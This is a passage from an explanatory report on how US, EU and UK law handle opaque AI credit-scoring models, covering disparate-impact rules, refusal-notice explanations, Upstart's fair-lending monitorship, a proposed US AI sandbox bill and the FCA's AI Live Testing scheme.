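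On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, proposed the change that November. It published the final rule on 22 April 2026, and the rule took effect on 21 July, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The regulation now states that the Act does not allow an effects test.

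The CFPB argues that the Act's wording, unlike that of some other laws against discrimination, does not provide for disparate-impact claims, according to WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*. NCLC, which is not neutral because it represents the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against the rule, replies that Congress, the courts and regulators had consistently held the opposite for 50 years. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group filed that suit on 29 October 2026, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It is the second against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading.

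The Federal Trade Commission, which polices some lenders, has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Gillis's test therefore has little support from federal regulators now. Lenders can still legally run it, and they might want to know the results in case a court or a later government restores the old standard. The CFPB's rule also does not change the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that law in 2015.

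Intentional discrimination remains illegal under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. An outcome test can help show where to look for it, but a gap in prices does not prove intent. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Final Rule Reshapes Fair Lending Enforcement Under ECOA* (2026) describes the rule's practical effect as a shift from statistical outcomes to how lenders make and document their decisions. This is nearly the opposite of what Gillis recommended.

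It also makes an opaque model harder to challenge. If a developer's notes show that the lender added postcodes because they track race, an investigator has evidence of intent. But if the algorithm found the same pattern on its own among 518 variables, there may be no such notes. On the CFPB's reading, the lender might then not have broken any rule, however large the gap.

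## Laws that give refused borrowers a right to reasons

The CFPB's 2026 rule ended the effects test under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but the Act also requires a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant why. Comparing approval rates cannot satisfy this duty, which Congress added in 1976. None of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns it. European law gives applicants a similar right to reasons.

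### The American rule

A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender cannot meet this requirement by writing only that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

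The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, an official interpretation of the regulation, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if it would puzzle the applicant. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short.

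The applicant therefore gets a short list of factors but no explanation of how the score combines them. Congress expected even this list to discourage discrimination, show people how to improve their credit and let them correct mistakes in the lender's information, but a false list would do none of these things.

In a May 2022 circular (Federal Register, 2022), the CFPB applied the duty to complex algorithms. A lender could not use a model that prevented it from giving accurate reasons, and could not defend itself by saying that it did not understand its own method. The CFPB did not forbid post hoc explanations, but it warned in a footnote that they only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

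The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) explained that a lender could not just tick the nearest reason on the checklist in the agency's sample forms. If an algorithm refused people because of their profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the rule. If it cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

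The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. In its notice, the CFPB (2025) argued that agencies should impose binding duties through regulations, not guidance. The duty to give accurate reasons remains, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The withdrawal did remove the CFPB's explicit warning to lenders about post hoc explanations. However, Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) notes that other regulators, plaintiffs and courts may have adopted positions from the withdrawn guidance.

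Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, writes that the CFPB restated the duty in a new circular in May 2026. Liput's description is so close to the 2022 circular that Liput may have confused the two.

### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. One example it gives is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A lender may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the customer's consent. The customer can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

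Many lenders buy their scores from credit bureaus. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a 2023 case about the German bureau SCHUFA that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court rejected the argument that a bureau only supplies a number and the lender decides.

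A dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month then required the Court to decide what a bureau must explain. An Austrian mobile operator refused the contract to a customer known as CK because an automated assessment by the bureau Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The bureau later sent CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. But according to the Viennese court hearing the case, this information showed very good credit standing. The Viennese court's expert thought the bureau should reveal its formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and a year of scores calculated by the same rule so that she could check the answer.

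In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. A company must explain its calculation even if it is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how different personal data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation). A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

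A backtest would not have exposed the problem in this case. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave CK contradicted the assessment that led to her being refused the contract, and would have done so even if the company's score predicted unpaid bills perfectly.

### Credit scoring under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk. Developers of such systems will have to manage risks, keep records and make the output clear enough for lenders to interpret. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The postponement was partly due to delays in writing technical standards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems that private lenders are already using by the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly.

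The European Union's *Article 86, EU AI Act* (2024) also gives people a right to ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, if no other EU law already gives them that right. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, notes that the GDPR's rule covers only fully automated decisions. The Act's right therefore mostly helps people whose cases a human also considered.

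The amendment did not expressly postpone Article 86, which was due to apply from August 2026. But the article depends on the definition of a high-risk system, and that definition does not apply to credit scoring until December 2027. Borrowers probably cannot use the new right before then. A lender that keeps an older system unchanged may not have to comply even after that, because the exemption for existing systems covers almost the whole Act.

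### One refusal, two different reasons

Suppose an American lender uses an opaque score to estimate each applicant's risk of default, and refuses anyone whose risk is above 8%. One applicant has a two-year credit history and uses 82% of their available credit. The lender refuses them because their estimated risk is 9%.

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition (2022)* proposes a method related to SHAP, called B-Shap, for choosing the reasons in such a case. The lender picks someone to compare the applicant with and runs the model on combinations of the two people's data. The table shows invented results for two possible comparisons.

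| Comparison | Estimated risk | With applicant's history | With applicant's credit use | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical applicant (12 years, 40% use) | 3.0% | 6.5% | 4.5% | 9.0% |
| Applicant who just passed (3 years, 60% use) | 7.5% | 7.7% | 8.6% | 9.0% |

In the first row, the short history adds 3.5 points if the lender substitutes it first and 4.5 if second, an average of 4. Credit use adds 1.5 or 2.5 points, an average of 2. The lender would therefore list length of credit history as the main reason.

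A counterfactual could point to credit use instead. Suppose the applicant would be approved either by reducing credit use from 82% to 79%, which would lower the estimated risk to 7.8%, or by having a five-year history with the same credit use. The applicant could pay off a small part of a card balance this month, but would have to wait three years for the longer history. A notice can easily include both reasons when the model has two inputs. If it has 300, the four factors with the largest SHAP shares may not include the one that is easiest to change.

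The lender can check the counterfactual by running the model again with credit use at 79% and every other input unchanged. If the estimate is 7.8%, the claim is true of that version of the model. This does not show that credit use was the principal reason for the refusal, and it does not guarantee approval. The lender may replace the model, or the applicant may empty a savings account to pay the card, which would change another input.

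The ranking depends on the chosen comparison. In the second row, the history adds 0.3 points on average and credit use adds 1.2, which reverses the order. The CFPB's interpretation lets lenders compare applicants either with everyone who applied or with those who just passed. It assumes that each factor has its own score, as in a points table, so a lender with an opaque model has to adapt the method. That lender could then send either list and defend it with correct arithmetic.

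*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models (2026)* similarly argues that exact arithmetic does not show that the lender chose the right comparison. The shares can also be too general to identify a reason. If a method groups all the data on a borrower's cards together, it may not show whether the problem was a high balance or a low limit.

### Advice and mechanism

SHAP can also give two refused applicants the same explanation when they need different advice. In an example from *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems (2020)*, it attributes half of each refusal to the size of the loan and half to income. One applicant could have got credit by either asking for a smaller loan or earning more, while the other would have needed to do both. An applicant who is told only about the equal split cannot tell whether one change would be enough, and might ask for a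 smaller loan and be refused again.

Advice may still leave an applicant wondering whether the decision was fair. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals (2022)* gives the example of a smoker who is refused life insurance. The counterfactual explanation is that he would be accepted if he stopped smoking, but he may feel cheated if the insurer accepted a friend who smokes. Learning that the insurer refuses every smoker with blood pressure of 140 or more would reassure him that it treats similar people alike, though this rule is less useful as advice. Neither explanation describes the calculation that turns his data into a decision. The applicant probably doesn't need that description, though a validator looking for a fault may.

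American lenders must give the principal reasons for a refusal, even when other advice would be more useful. If a short credit history was a principal reason, the notice must include it even though the applicant can do nothing about it this year. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons (2019)* observes that principal reasons are less precise than counterfactuals because they come from law rather than computer science, so more kinds of explanation can satisfy the rule. The European Court put more weight on helping people challenge a decision, and a counterfactual may serve that purpose well.

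### Whether a post hoc reason is enough

Supporters of post hoc explanations have a good legal argument, because neither American nor European law expressly requires an interpretable model and the CFPB's interpretation lets lenders choose reasons in various ways. The Court of Justice went further and rejected a bare formula as an explanation, so a lender that disclosed its whole model would still have to explain the decision.

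Opponents reply that a plausible but false reason is worse than none. An applicant might spend a year fixing something that hardly mattered, and a reason that left out a stand-in for race would conceal the discrimination the notice is supposed to discourage. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, has argued since 2019 that lenders and others making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Researchers from the FCA and the Bank of England were more favourable to explaining opaque models after the fact, but also warned that such explanations might be only indicative and might not satisfy consumers or regulators.

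Testing the explanations can't easily settle the argument, because researchers disagree about what makes an explanation faithful. For example, the applicant who needed both a smaller loan and a higher income might get a notice that mentions only the loan. That reason passes a test that keeps the loan amount and gives every other input a typical value, because the model still refuses. It fails a test that changes only the loan amount to a typical value, because the model still refuses on the basis of income.

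Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three established measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They think an explanation's purpose can justify choosing one measure over another. They applied this idea to an American bank's proposed method, which ranks reasons by their average B-Shap contribution, and found that the rules on refusal notices supported some of the bank's choices but left others open.

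An interpretable model would remove only some of this ambiguity. Regulation B's two comparisons can produce different lists even for a points table that everyone can read. But a points table has no interactions to divide between factors, and anyone who has the table can check the notice by hand, whereas an applicant judged by an opaque score has to trust the lender.

A supervisor could reduce that dependence by rerunning the model for a sample of refusal notices. If changing the factor given as the first reason to a typical value barely moves the score in 200 of 1,000 cases, the lender should explain why. This test doesn't use repayment records, so it isn't outcome testing, and the strong claim that good outcomes are sufficient therefore fails for refusal notices. The lender needs explainability, which it may be able to achieve without full interpretability.

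### How much accuracy interpretable models lose

The case for using an interpretable model anyway depends partly on how many good borrowers it would misjudge. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations (2026)* uses Lessmann and colleagues' 2015 comparison of 41 methods as its baseline. Methods that combine many models gained 3 to 5 points on AUC, the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, so they would put about three to five more of every 100 such pairs in the right order.

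More recent evidence suggests that a well-designed interpretable model can come closer to the performance of an opaque one. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring (2025)* used SHAP on data from the American online lender Lending Club to find the ten most useful inputs to an opaque model. It discarded the other 88.5% and trained two kinds of interpretable model on those ten. One adds up a separate curve for each input, sometimes with curves for pairs of inputs. The other is a standard regression with extra terms taken from small decision trees. Both performed comparably to the opaque model, much as a linear regression did in the simulation by Blattner and colleagues.

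Each of these results comes from one dataset of people who had already obtained credit. They are weak evidence about applicants with short or unusual records, for whom a complex model might detect signs of reliability that a simpler one misses. If the loss is as small as these results suggest, most lenders have little to gain by risking false explanations. If it is closer to 5 points, some people who would have repaid will be refused, even though the reasons they are given are accurate.

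## Waivers for tested models in the United States

The online lender Upstart built its business on the idea that a complex model can find good borrowers whom lenders using simpler scores would refuse. Its machine-learning model uses applicants' education as well as their credit history. In 2017 the CFPB gave Upstart some protection from enforcement, and Upstart agreed to report how the model performed. A federal bill would let many more firms seek relief from rules while they test AI, but would guarantee regulators much less evidence in return.

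### The no-action letter

In a no-action letter, a regulator's staff state that they do not plan to act against a particular practice. In their letter to Upstart, CFPB staff wrote that they had "no present intention" of recommending action under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act over the company's model (CFPB, 2017). The letter covered the model's use only for unsecured loans, not credit cards or mortgages, and was to expire after three years.

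The letter did not waive the Act, which still applied to every loan, and it did not bind courts or other agencies. CFPB staff could revoke it at any time and for any reason. They could also recommend action over Upstart's past conduct if the company had supplied inaccurate facts or broken its commitments. In its announcement, the CFPB said that Upstart would regularly report on its lending and compliance, and that this information would help the agency understand how unconventional data affect lending decisions.

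The reports compared Upstart's model with a hypothetical one that used traditional credit data and no machine learning, according to the Chicago Fed's *Recent Fair Lending Developments*. In August 2019 the CFPB published results that Upstart had supplied. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than the traditional model, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower (for example, 16.8% instead of 20%). Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested.

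These figures compare two models' decisions, so they do not show how many of the extra borrowers repaid. Similar percentage gains can also leave one group at least as far behind as before. Suppose a traditional model approves 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, and a new model raises each rate by a quarter, to 62.5% and 50%. The new model still approves Black applicants at 0.8 times the white rate, and the gap has grown from 10 percentage points to 12.5.

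The CFPB issued a second letter in November 2020 with stricter conditions. Upstart had to notify the agency before significantly changing the model and regularly provide documentation, including a technical report on the model's components, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues new no-action letter to Upstart* (2020). Besides test results, the CFPB was now collecting some of the material it would need to review the model's conceptual soundness.

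The duty to give notice led to the end of the arrangement. In spring 2022, Upstart told the CFPB that it wanted to add many variables to the model. The CFPB needed time to review them, so Upstart asked it to end the letter, giving up the letter's protection in order to update its model quickly. The CFPB ended the letter that June.

### The outside monitor

Upstart had also agreed to outside testing. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that lenders' use of education data could penalise people who had attended historically Black colleges. Upstart disputed this, but stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores. On 1 December 2020, the day after the second no-action letter, Upstart signed an agreement with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation. Under the agreement, the law firm Relman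 Colfax would test the model as an independent monitor.

Under the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), Upstart paid for the monitor's work, up to $1.75 million, and promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations. The two groups promised not to sue Upstart over its lending platform while the agreement lasted, or to publicly disparage its no-action letters. If Upstart refused a recommendation, the groups could end the agreement and regain the right to sue. The monitor could not publish Upstart's specific test results, so outsiders cannot check the monitor's calculations.

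Upstart had to disclose only as much about its algorithms as the monitor needed for the tests, and it did not have to disclose its source code. The monitor worked with loan data, a list of the model's variables and a facsimile of the model, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021). It could remove variables from the facsimile, change its settings and retrain it. If a new version looked promising, the monitor could check the result by training the same version inside Upstart's systems.

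This was more than outcome testing, because the monitor could build and test different models, which a supervisor with only Upstart's loan records could not have done. But the monitor did not need to understand how the model combined its inputs to reach a score.

### What the monitor found

Lenders outside the mortgage market usually don't know their applicants' race, so the monitor used estimates based on surnames and addresses. An applicant with an estimated 50% chance of being Black counted as half a Black applicant. The monitor then calculated an adverse impact ratio by dividing each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group, such as white applicants. For example, if a model approves 34% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.85. The monitor investigated further if a ratio was below 0.90 and the difference in approval rates was unlikely to be due to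 chance.

Only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, both in the first tests, which used applications from early 2021, and in later ones. Differences in interest rates did not exceed the monitor's threshold. Upstart replied that lower approval rates for Black applicants were an industry-wide problem caused by decades of racial inequality, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

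The ratios do not prove that Upstart broke the law, because the monitor did not adjust them for applicants' credit histories. It left them unadjusted because it reasoned that even a legitimate credit factor may have a less harmful substitute. It therefore began to look for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that meets the lender's legitimate needs about as well as the current one but with a smaller disparity.

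The monitor, Relman Colfax, also tested whether any variable acted as a close proxy for race and found no evidence that one did. But it could test the variables only as they entered the model, so it could not rule out proxies that the model formed by combining them. It suggested that Upstart keep weighing the benefits of its model against this risk and the feasibility of a more interpretable one. In this case the monitor's tests were not enough, and an interpretable model would have helped.

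### Two fairer models

The monitor looked for an alternative by trying many combinations of Upstart's variables and settings and measuring each resulting model's accuracy and approval ratios. In its third report, Relman Colfax (2022) focused on two of these models, Model 2 and Model 4. Both improved the approval ratio for Black applicants, and Model 4 would have brought every group's ratio to at least 0.90.

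| Change from Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (points) | +4.8 | +15.3 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The error score covers predictions of both default and early repayment, since an investor loses interest payments when a borrower repays early. Its scale is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how serious an extra 4.8 points is. The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, which the monitor knew to be false.

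Upstart earns fees on loans that banks and investors fund, so either alternative would have directly increased Upstart's income while reducing the funders' income. Upstart argued that it depended on these funders and that they were very sensitive to accuracy.

Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished. The monitor said it would probably have recommended Model 2, but by then Model 2 was a version of an outdated model. The monitor instead recommended its method for future updates.

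### The dispute over accuracy

Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how much accuracy a lender should give up for a fairer model. The monitor tested the existing model on five portions of the data and estimated that, if it repeated the exercise on new data, the average error would fall within 10 points of the original about two-thirds of the time. The monitor accepted any alternative whose average error was within that range, so Model 2 passed and Model 4 failed.

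Upstart compared both models on the same portions and checked whether the difference was reliable. Suppose the existing model's errors on five portions are 100, 120, 90, 110 and 130, and the alternative's error is 5 points higher on each. The existing model's average error is 110, with a standard error of about 7, so the alternative's average of 115 falls within that range. The monitor would accept the alternative, but Upstart would reject it because its error was higher on every portion.

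Upstart has the better statistical argument. The monitor's range shows how noisy the measurements are, not how much accuracy a lender can acceptably lose. The range also narrows with more testing. The monitor estimated that using Upstart's usual 15 portions would have reduced it to about 5 points, so Model 2 would only just have passed. Upstart typically updated its model for average gains as small as 1 point, which suggests it did not consider 4.8 points trivial.

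A reliable difference may still be too small to matter, and the monitor had some evidence for this. It trained an ordinary model and a fairer one on loans made before December 2018. The fairer model's error was 8.9 points higher than the ordinary model's on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. This is suggestive, but the monitor had used data up to 2021 to decide which variables to remove, so the fairer model benefited from some information from after the training period. The monitor also found that Model 2 predicted defaults as well as the existing model did.

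In its final report, Relman Colfax (2024) warned that Upstart's standard could make the search for alternatives pointless. Developers have already tuned the existing model to minimise its error, so a fairer model will often be slightly less accurate. A lender that accepts no loss of accuracy will rarely adopt one. Upstart replied that its approach could still lead to substantial improvements, but the monitor did not verify this claim.

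The law did not settle the dispute. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, the question was whether a lender could "reasonably" meet its needs as well with a less discriminatory method, and the monitor conceded that a court might side with Upstart. The CFPB removed the effects test in July 2026, so the regulation no longer requires lenders to answer that question.

A better explanation of the model probably would not have settled the dispute either. Both sides had estimates of what Model 2 would cost and whom it would help, but they needed a rule for weighing the costs against the benefits, and no test of a model can supply one.

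Upstart adopted nearly all the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and improved tests before every update. The monitoring ended in March 2024 with the main disagreement unresolved, as Upstart (2024) and the two groups announced jointly.

### The federal bill for AI test projects

Members of both parties introduced the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act in July 2025. Its sponsors include French Hill, the Republican chair of the House Financial Services Committee, and Senator Mike Rounds, according to Akin's *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill to Promote AI in Financial Services* (2025).

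The committee passed an amended version on 24 June 2026, according to *Sandbox or Quicksand*, a critique written for the advocacy coalition Americans for Financial Reform (Woodall, 2026). A Senate bill on crypto markets introduced on 22 July included a similar measure. Both chambers were still considering the legislation in August.

The *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025), as Senator Rounds introduced it, would cover firms under seven federal financial agencies. Those firms include banks, credit unions, securities brokers and lenders such as Upstart, but the bill excludes the business of insurance. A firm could apply to run an "AI test project", a financial product or service that makes substantial use of AI, though the bill does not define "substantial".

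The firm would have to propose an "alternative compliance strategy", which names a regulation that the firm wants the agency to waive or modify and another way to comply with it. The firm would have to explain why the alternative is essential to its operation and how it would manage the risks. It would also have to propose an end date and limits on the project's size and growth.

For example, a lender like Upstart might ask the CFPB to let it send refused applicants a counterfactual explanation instead of the principal reasons that Regulation B requires. A bank would need approval from both its own supervisor and the CFPB, because the CFPB wrote the regulation. If the agencies approved the request, they could enforce the regulation's requirements for refusal notices only as modified. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act would still require reasons, since the Senate text allows waivers only from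 regulations. Orrick (2025) describes the House bill as covering statutes too.

The agency would have 120 days to decide and could extend the deadline by another 120 days. If it had not decided by the end of the extension, the application would take effect automatically. The text does not specify what happens if the agency misses the first deadline without extending it.

If the agency refused an application, it would have to give written reasons and wait at least 30 days before taking any enforcement action related to the project. The firm could submit amended applications, but no more than two that were substantially similar to the one refused.

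The text does not list any results that firms must report during a project. The agencies would have to report to Congress on the outcomes within two years of the law's passage and then every year for seven years. Their reports would contain only combined findings, without firms' names or confidential business information.

### The case for the bill and its critics

The sponsors want firms to be able to experiment with AI without fear of enforcement. Their concern is reasonable where a rule assumes older technology, as the CFPB's interpretation of the rule on refusal notices does. A firm unsure how to comply may abandon a useful product, and the agency could learn from a trial how to improve the rule. But many trials need no waiver, and Britain's FCA runs live tests with all rules in force.

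Woodall argues that the bill would make approval close to automatic, and the Senate text largely supports this. An agency would have to approve an application if the firm showed that it "more likely than not" met the requirements. One requirement is that the project would not pose a systemic risk to the financial system. On a literal reading, a 51% chance that the project posed no such risk would satisfy this requirement.

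Woodall's further warning that firms could obtain total immunity from federal rules overstates what the Senate text would allow. A waiver would affect only the regulations named in the application, and agencies could still act against fraud and unsafe or unsound practices. The text restricts enforcement by financial agencies and does not mention lawsuits by customers. Within those limits, a lender using AI could still get permission to do something that remained forbidden to a lender using loan officers.

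The claim that agencies could not impose the conditions they needed is even weaker. The Senate text allows an agency to approve a project with "additional limitations or conditions" of its own choosing. Woodall dismisses similar wording as not meaningful, but an agency could plausibly use it to require monthly test results or an outside monitor. The real danger is that a project could start without any conditions because the agency had failed to answer.

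Woodall is right that the bill does not require continuing tests or audits. The Senate text also does not mention fair lending. An amended House version would make firms describe any "applicable" risk assessments, testing and monitoring in their applications, but a description of testing need not include the results.

Stopping a harmful project would be difficult, as Woodall argues. Agency rules would have to let each project run for at least a year, and the Senate text sets no maximum. An agency could ask a court to stop a project that posed an immediate danger to consumers or a risk to financial markets. But this power appears in the paragraph on refused applications, so it may not cover approved projects.

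Agencies would also have to set consequences for firms that broke the terms of their projects. These consequences might include ending the project, but a model can harm customers even when the firm keeps to the terms. The House version adds a power to order a project to stop, but according to Woodall, this power applies only once the harm is "unmitigable or irreparable".

### What regulators could learn

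Upstart's reports compared its model with a traditional one on approvals and interest rates, but the bill does not require any comparison. Suppose 20 lenders receive different waivers and report that 4% of their borrowers defaulted. The agency could not tell whether the waivers made any difference without knowing how similar borrowers fared under the ordinary rules, and a combined report to Congress would not show which waivers had worked.

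The results Upstart gave the CFPB showed that its model approved more people in every group than a traditional model would. The monitor then asked instead whether the model approved Black applicants at nearly the same rate as white applicants, and whether another model could do better, and found a disparity. Under the bill, the firm could choose what to test and how, unless the agency intervened.

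The CFPB could withdraw its letter without going to court, which would have restored the ordinary risk of enforcement, but Upstart could have kept using the model. The monitor could not stop the model either. When Upstart rejected the monitor's main recommendation, the advocacy groups could only end the agreement and regain the right to sue. Upstart remained subject to the law throughout, but a firm with a waiver would not be subject to the waived rule in its usual form, so its regulator would need a quicker way to stop the project.

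The bill lets an agency set conditions on a waiver, which it could use to require better trials. The CFPB could require the lender that wants to send counterfactual explanations to choose at random which refused applicants receive one and which receive the usual reasons. The agency could then compare how many people in each group corrected an error or later obtained credit. It could also make the waiver lapse if the new notices did worse. It would have to set both conditions before the deadline for automatic approval.

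## Live testing of AI by the UK Financial Conduct Authority

Firms in the FCA's AI Live Testing scheme try out AI in real conditions while every rule still applies, whereas the bill in Congress would let American firms test AI under relaxed rules.

### Who takes part and what they test

The FCA proposed its AI Live Testing scheme in April 2025 and planned to start work with the first firms that October. The scheme is meant for firms that have a working AI system but hesitate to release it. According to the FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025), many firms reported that their prototypes worked but got no further, partly because the firms lacked skilled staff or were unsure how the rules applied.

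Firms apply to take part, and the FCA chooses among them. It planned two groups of about five to ten firms each, and was willing to take more depending on the range of uses and how well the group represented the industry. But a firm that knows its controls are weak has little reason to apply, so good results from the volunteers would be weak evidence about other firms.

The first group included the lender Gain Credit, the home insurer Homeprotect, the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and Lloyds Banking Group's pensions business, Scottish Widows. In spring 2026 the FCA (2026) announced a second group of eight: Barclays, UBS, the credit bureau Experian, the payments company GoCardless, Scottish Widows again, Aereve, Coadjute and Palindrome. They began testing in April and are due to finish by the end of the year. The FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

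The second group's tests include investment suggestions for customers, insights into people's credit scores, AI agents that make payments, identity checks and money laundering detection. The FCA did not list any use of AI to approve or refuse loans.

The FCA runs the scheme with Advai, a London company that specialises in automated testing of AI. They help each firm work out how to manage the risks of its AI system and how to monitor it in use. The FCA's announcement mentions no pass mark, so a firm that completes the scheme has not necessarily met any particular standard.

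The FCA expects firms to manage AI risks under its existing rules, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) explains. The main rules are the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes named managers personally accountable. Firms must also be able to keep important services running through a disruption. A firm is still responsible if its chatbot misleads a customer about a pension during a live test.

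Some respondents to the FCA's proposal wanted "regulatory comfort", perhaps in the form of individual guidance. Under the FCA's handbook, a firm that follows such guidance in the circumstances it covers can expect the FCA to treat it as complying with the rule to which the guidance relates, but the guidance does not bind a court.

Respondents also wanted the FCA to keep live testing separate from its supervision of the same firms. A bank may be more open about a model's failures if it does not expect supervisors to use them against it. But stricter separation also means that the FCA's supervisors learn less from the tests.

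### The argument for relying on outcomes

Some respondents argued that the scheme could show where "robust, reliable, demonstrable and consistently beneficial outcomes" give enough assurance, even if nobody can explain step by step how the AI works. This is the weak claim for testing, and the FCA reported it without adopting it. Only 15 of the 67 responses came from regulated firms. The others came from consultancies, universities, civil society groups and technology companies, some of which sell AI.

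Other respondents doubted that testing could be relied on so heavily. They pointed out that a model can behave very differently in use than in validation, and that its performance can become erratic as new data diverge from its training data. Some said that firms tended to rely on their own models because vendors disclosed too little about theirs. That fits poorly with the authorities' 2026 survey, in which outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated most important.

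Even respondents who favoured testing did not know what result would be good enough. They asked whether 90% accuracy was enough or a firm should insist on 95%, and whether a model had to match human staff or clearly beat them. One firm complained that people expect AI to be nearly perfect even when it already does better than a person could. Explaining how a model works would not answer these questions, because the FCA or the firm has to decide how many mistakes of each kind it will tolerate.

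### What the FCA still asks about explanations

In its *AI Update* of April 2024, the FCA acknowledged that its rules did not specifically address the transparency or explainability of AI. It relied instead on broader duties, such as giving customers information they can understand. Banks' model-risk teams must also follow the Bank of England's SS1/23, which covers explainability more directly.

The FCA's interest in explanations has mostly concerned customers. In the FCA's evidence to Parliament's Treasury Committee, David Geale linked explainability to decisions that affect consumers, according to the law firm BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025). Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service* reports that explaining AI to customers was also a theme of the FCA's 2025 AI Sprint, an event with industry. In a November 2026 statement on agentic AI, the FCA warned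 firms to communicate transparently, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (2026).

One of the live-tested uses is AI that explains credit scores to customers. Suppose a credit bureau uses AI to tell a customer that their score fell by 30 points because they opened a new card. The bureau can check this by recalculating the score without the card. If the score rises by only 5 points, the explanation was misleading, and the customer may now avoid opening cards for no good reason. A tester could run this check on thousands of messages without knowing how the AI writes them, as long as the bureau's scoring formula is known. A bank that uses an opaque model to calculate the score itself could do the same recalculation, but would still have to choose which comparison to make.

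The FCA published its report on good and poor practice on 19 October 2026. The report focuses on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), a reprint of a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Some of the report's examples came from AI Live Testing, but it could not include the second group's final results because that group was still testing.

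Latham & Watkins expects closer scrutiny of firms' AI. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers also expect a crackdown after the FCA found AI failings at more than 200 firms. If that report is right, ordinary supervision has reached many more firms than live testing, which has involved fewer than 20.

Managers may still not know how much they need to understand about the AI they approve. Some respondents to the FCA's proposal said that uncertainty about what counts as "reasonable steps" under the senior managers regime was making managers reluctant to approve AI. David Rundle, a partner at BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the October report does little to clarify what regulators expect. A manager with good test results but no explanation of the model therefore cannot be sure that the results would be an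 adequate defence.

### Project Noor

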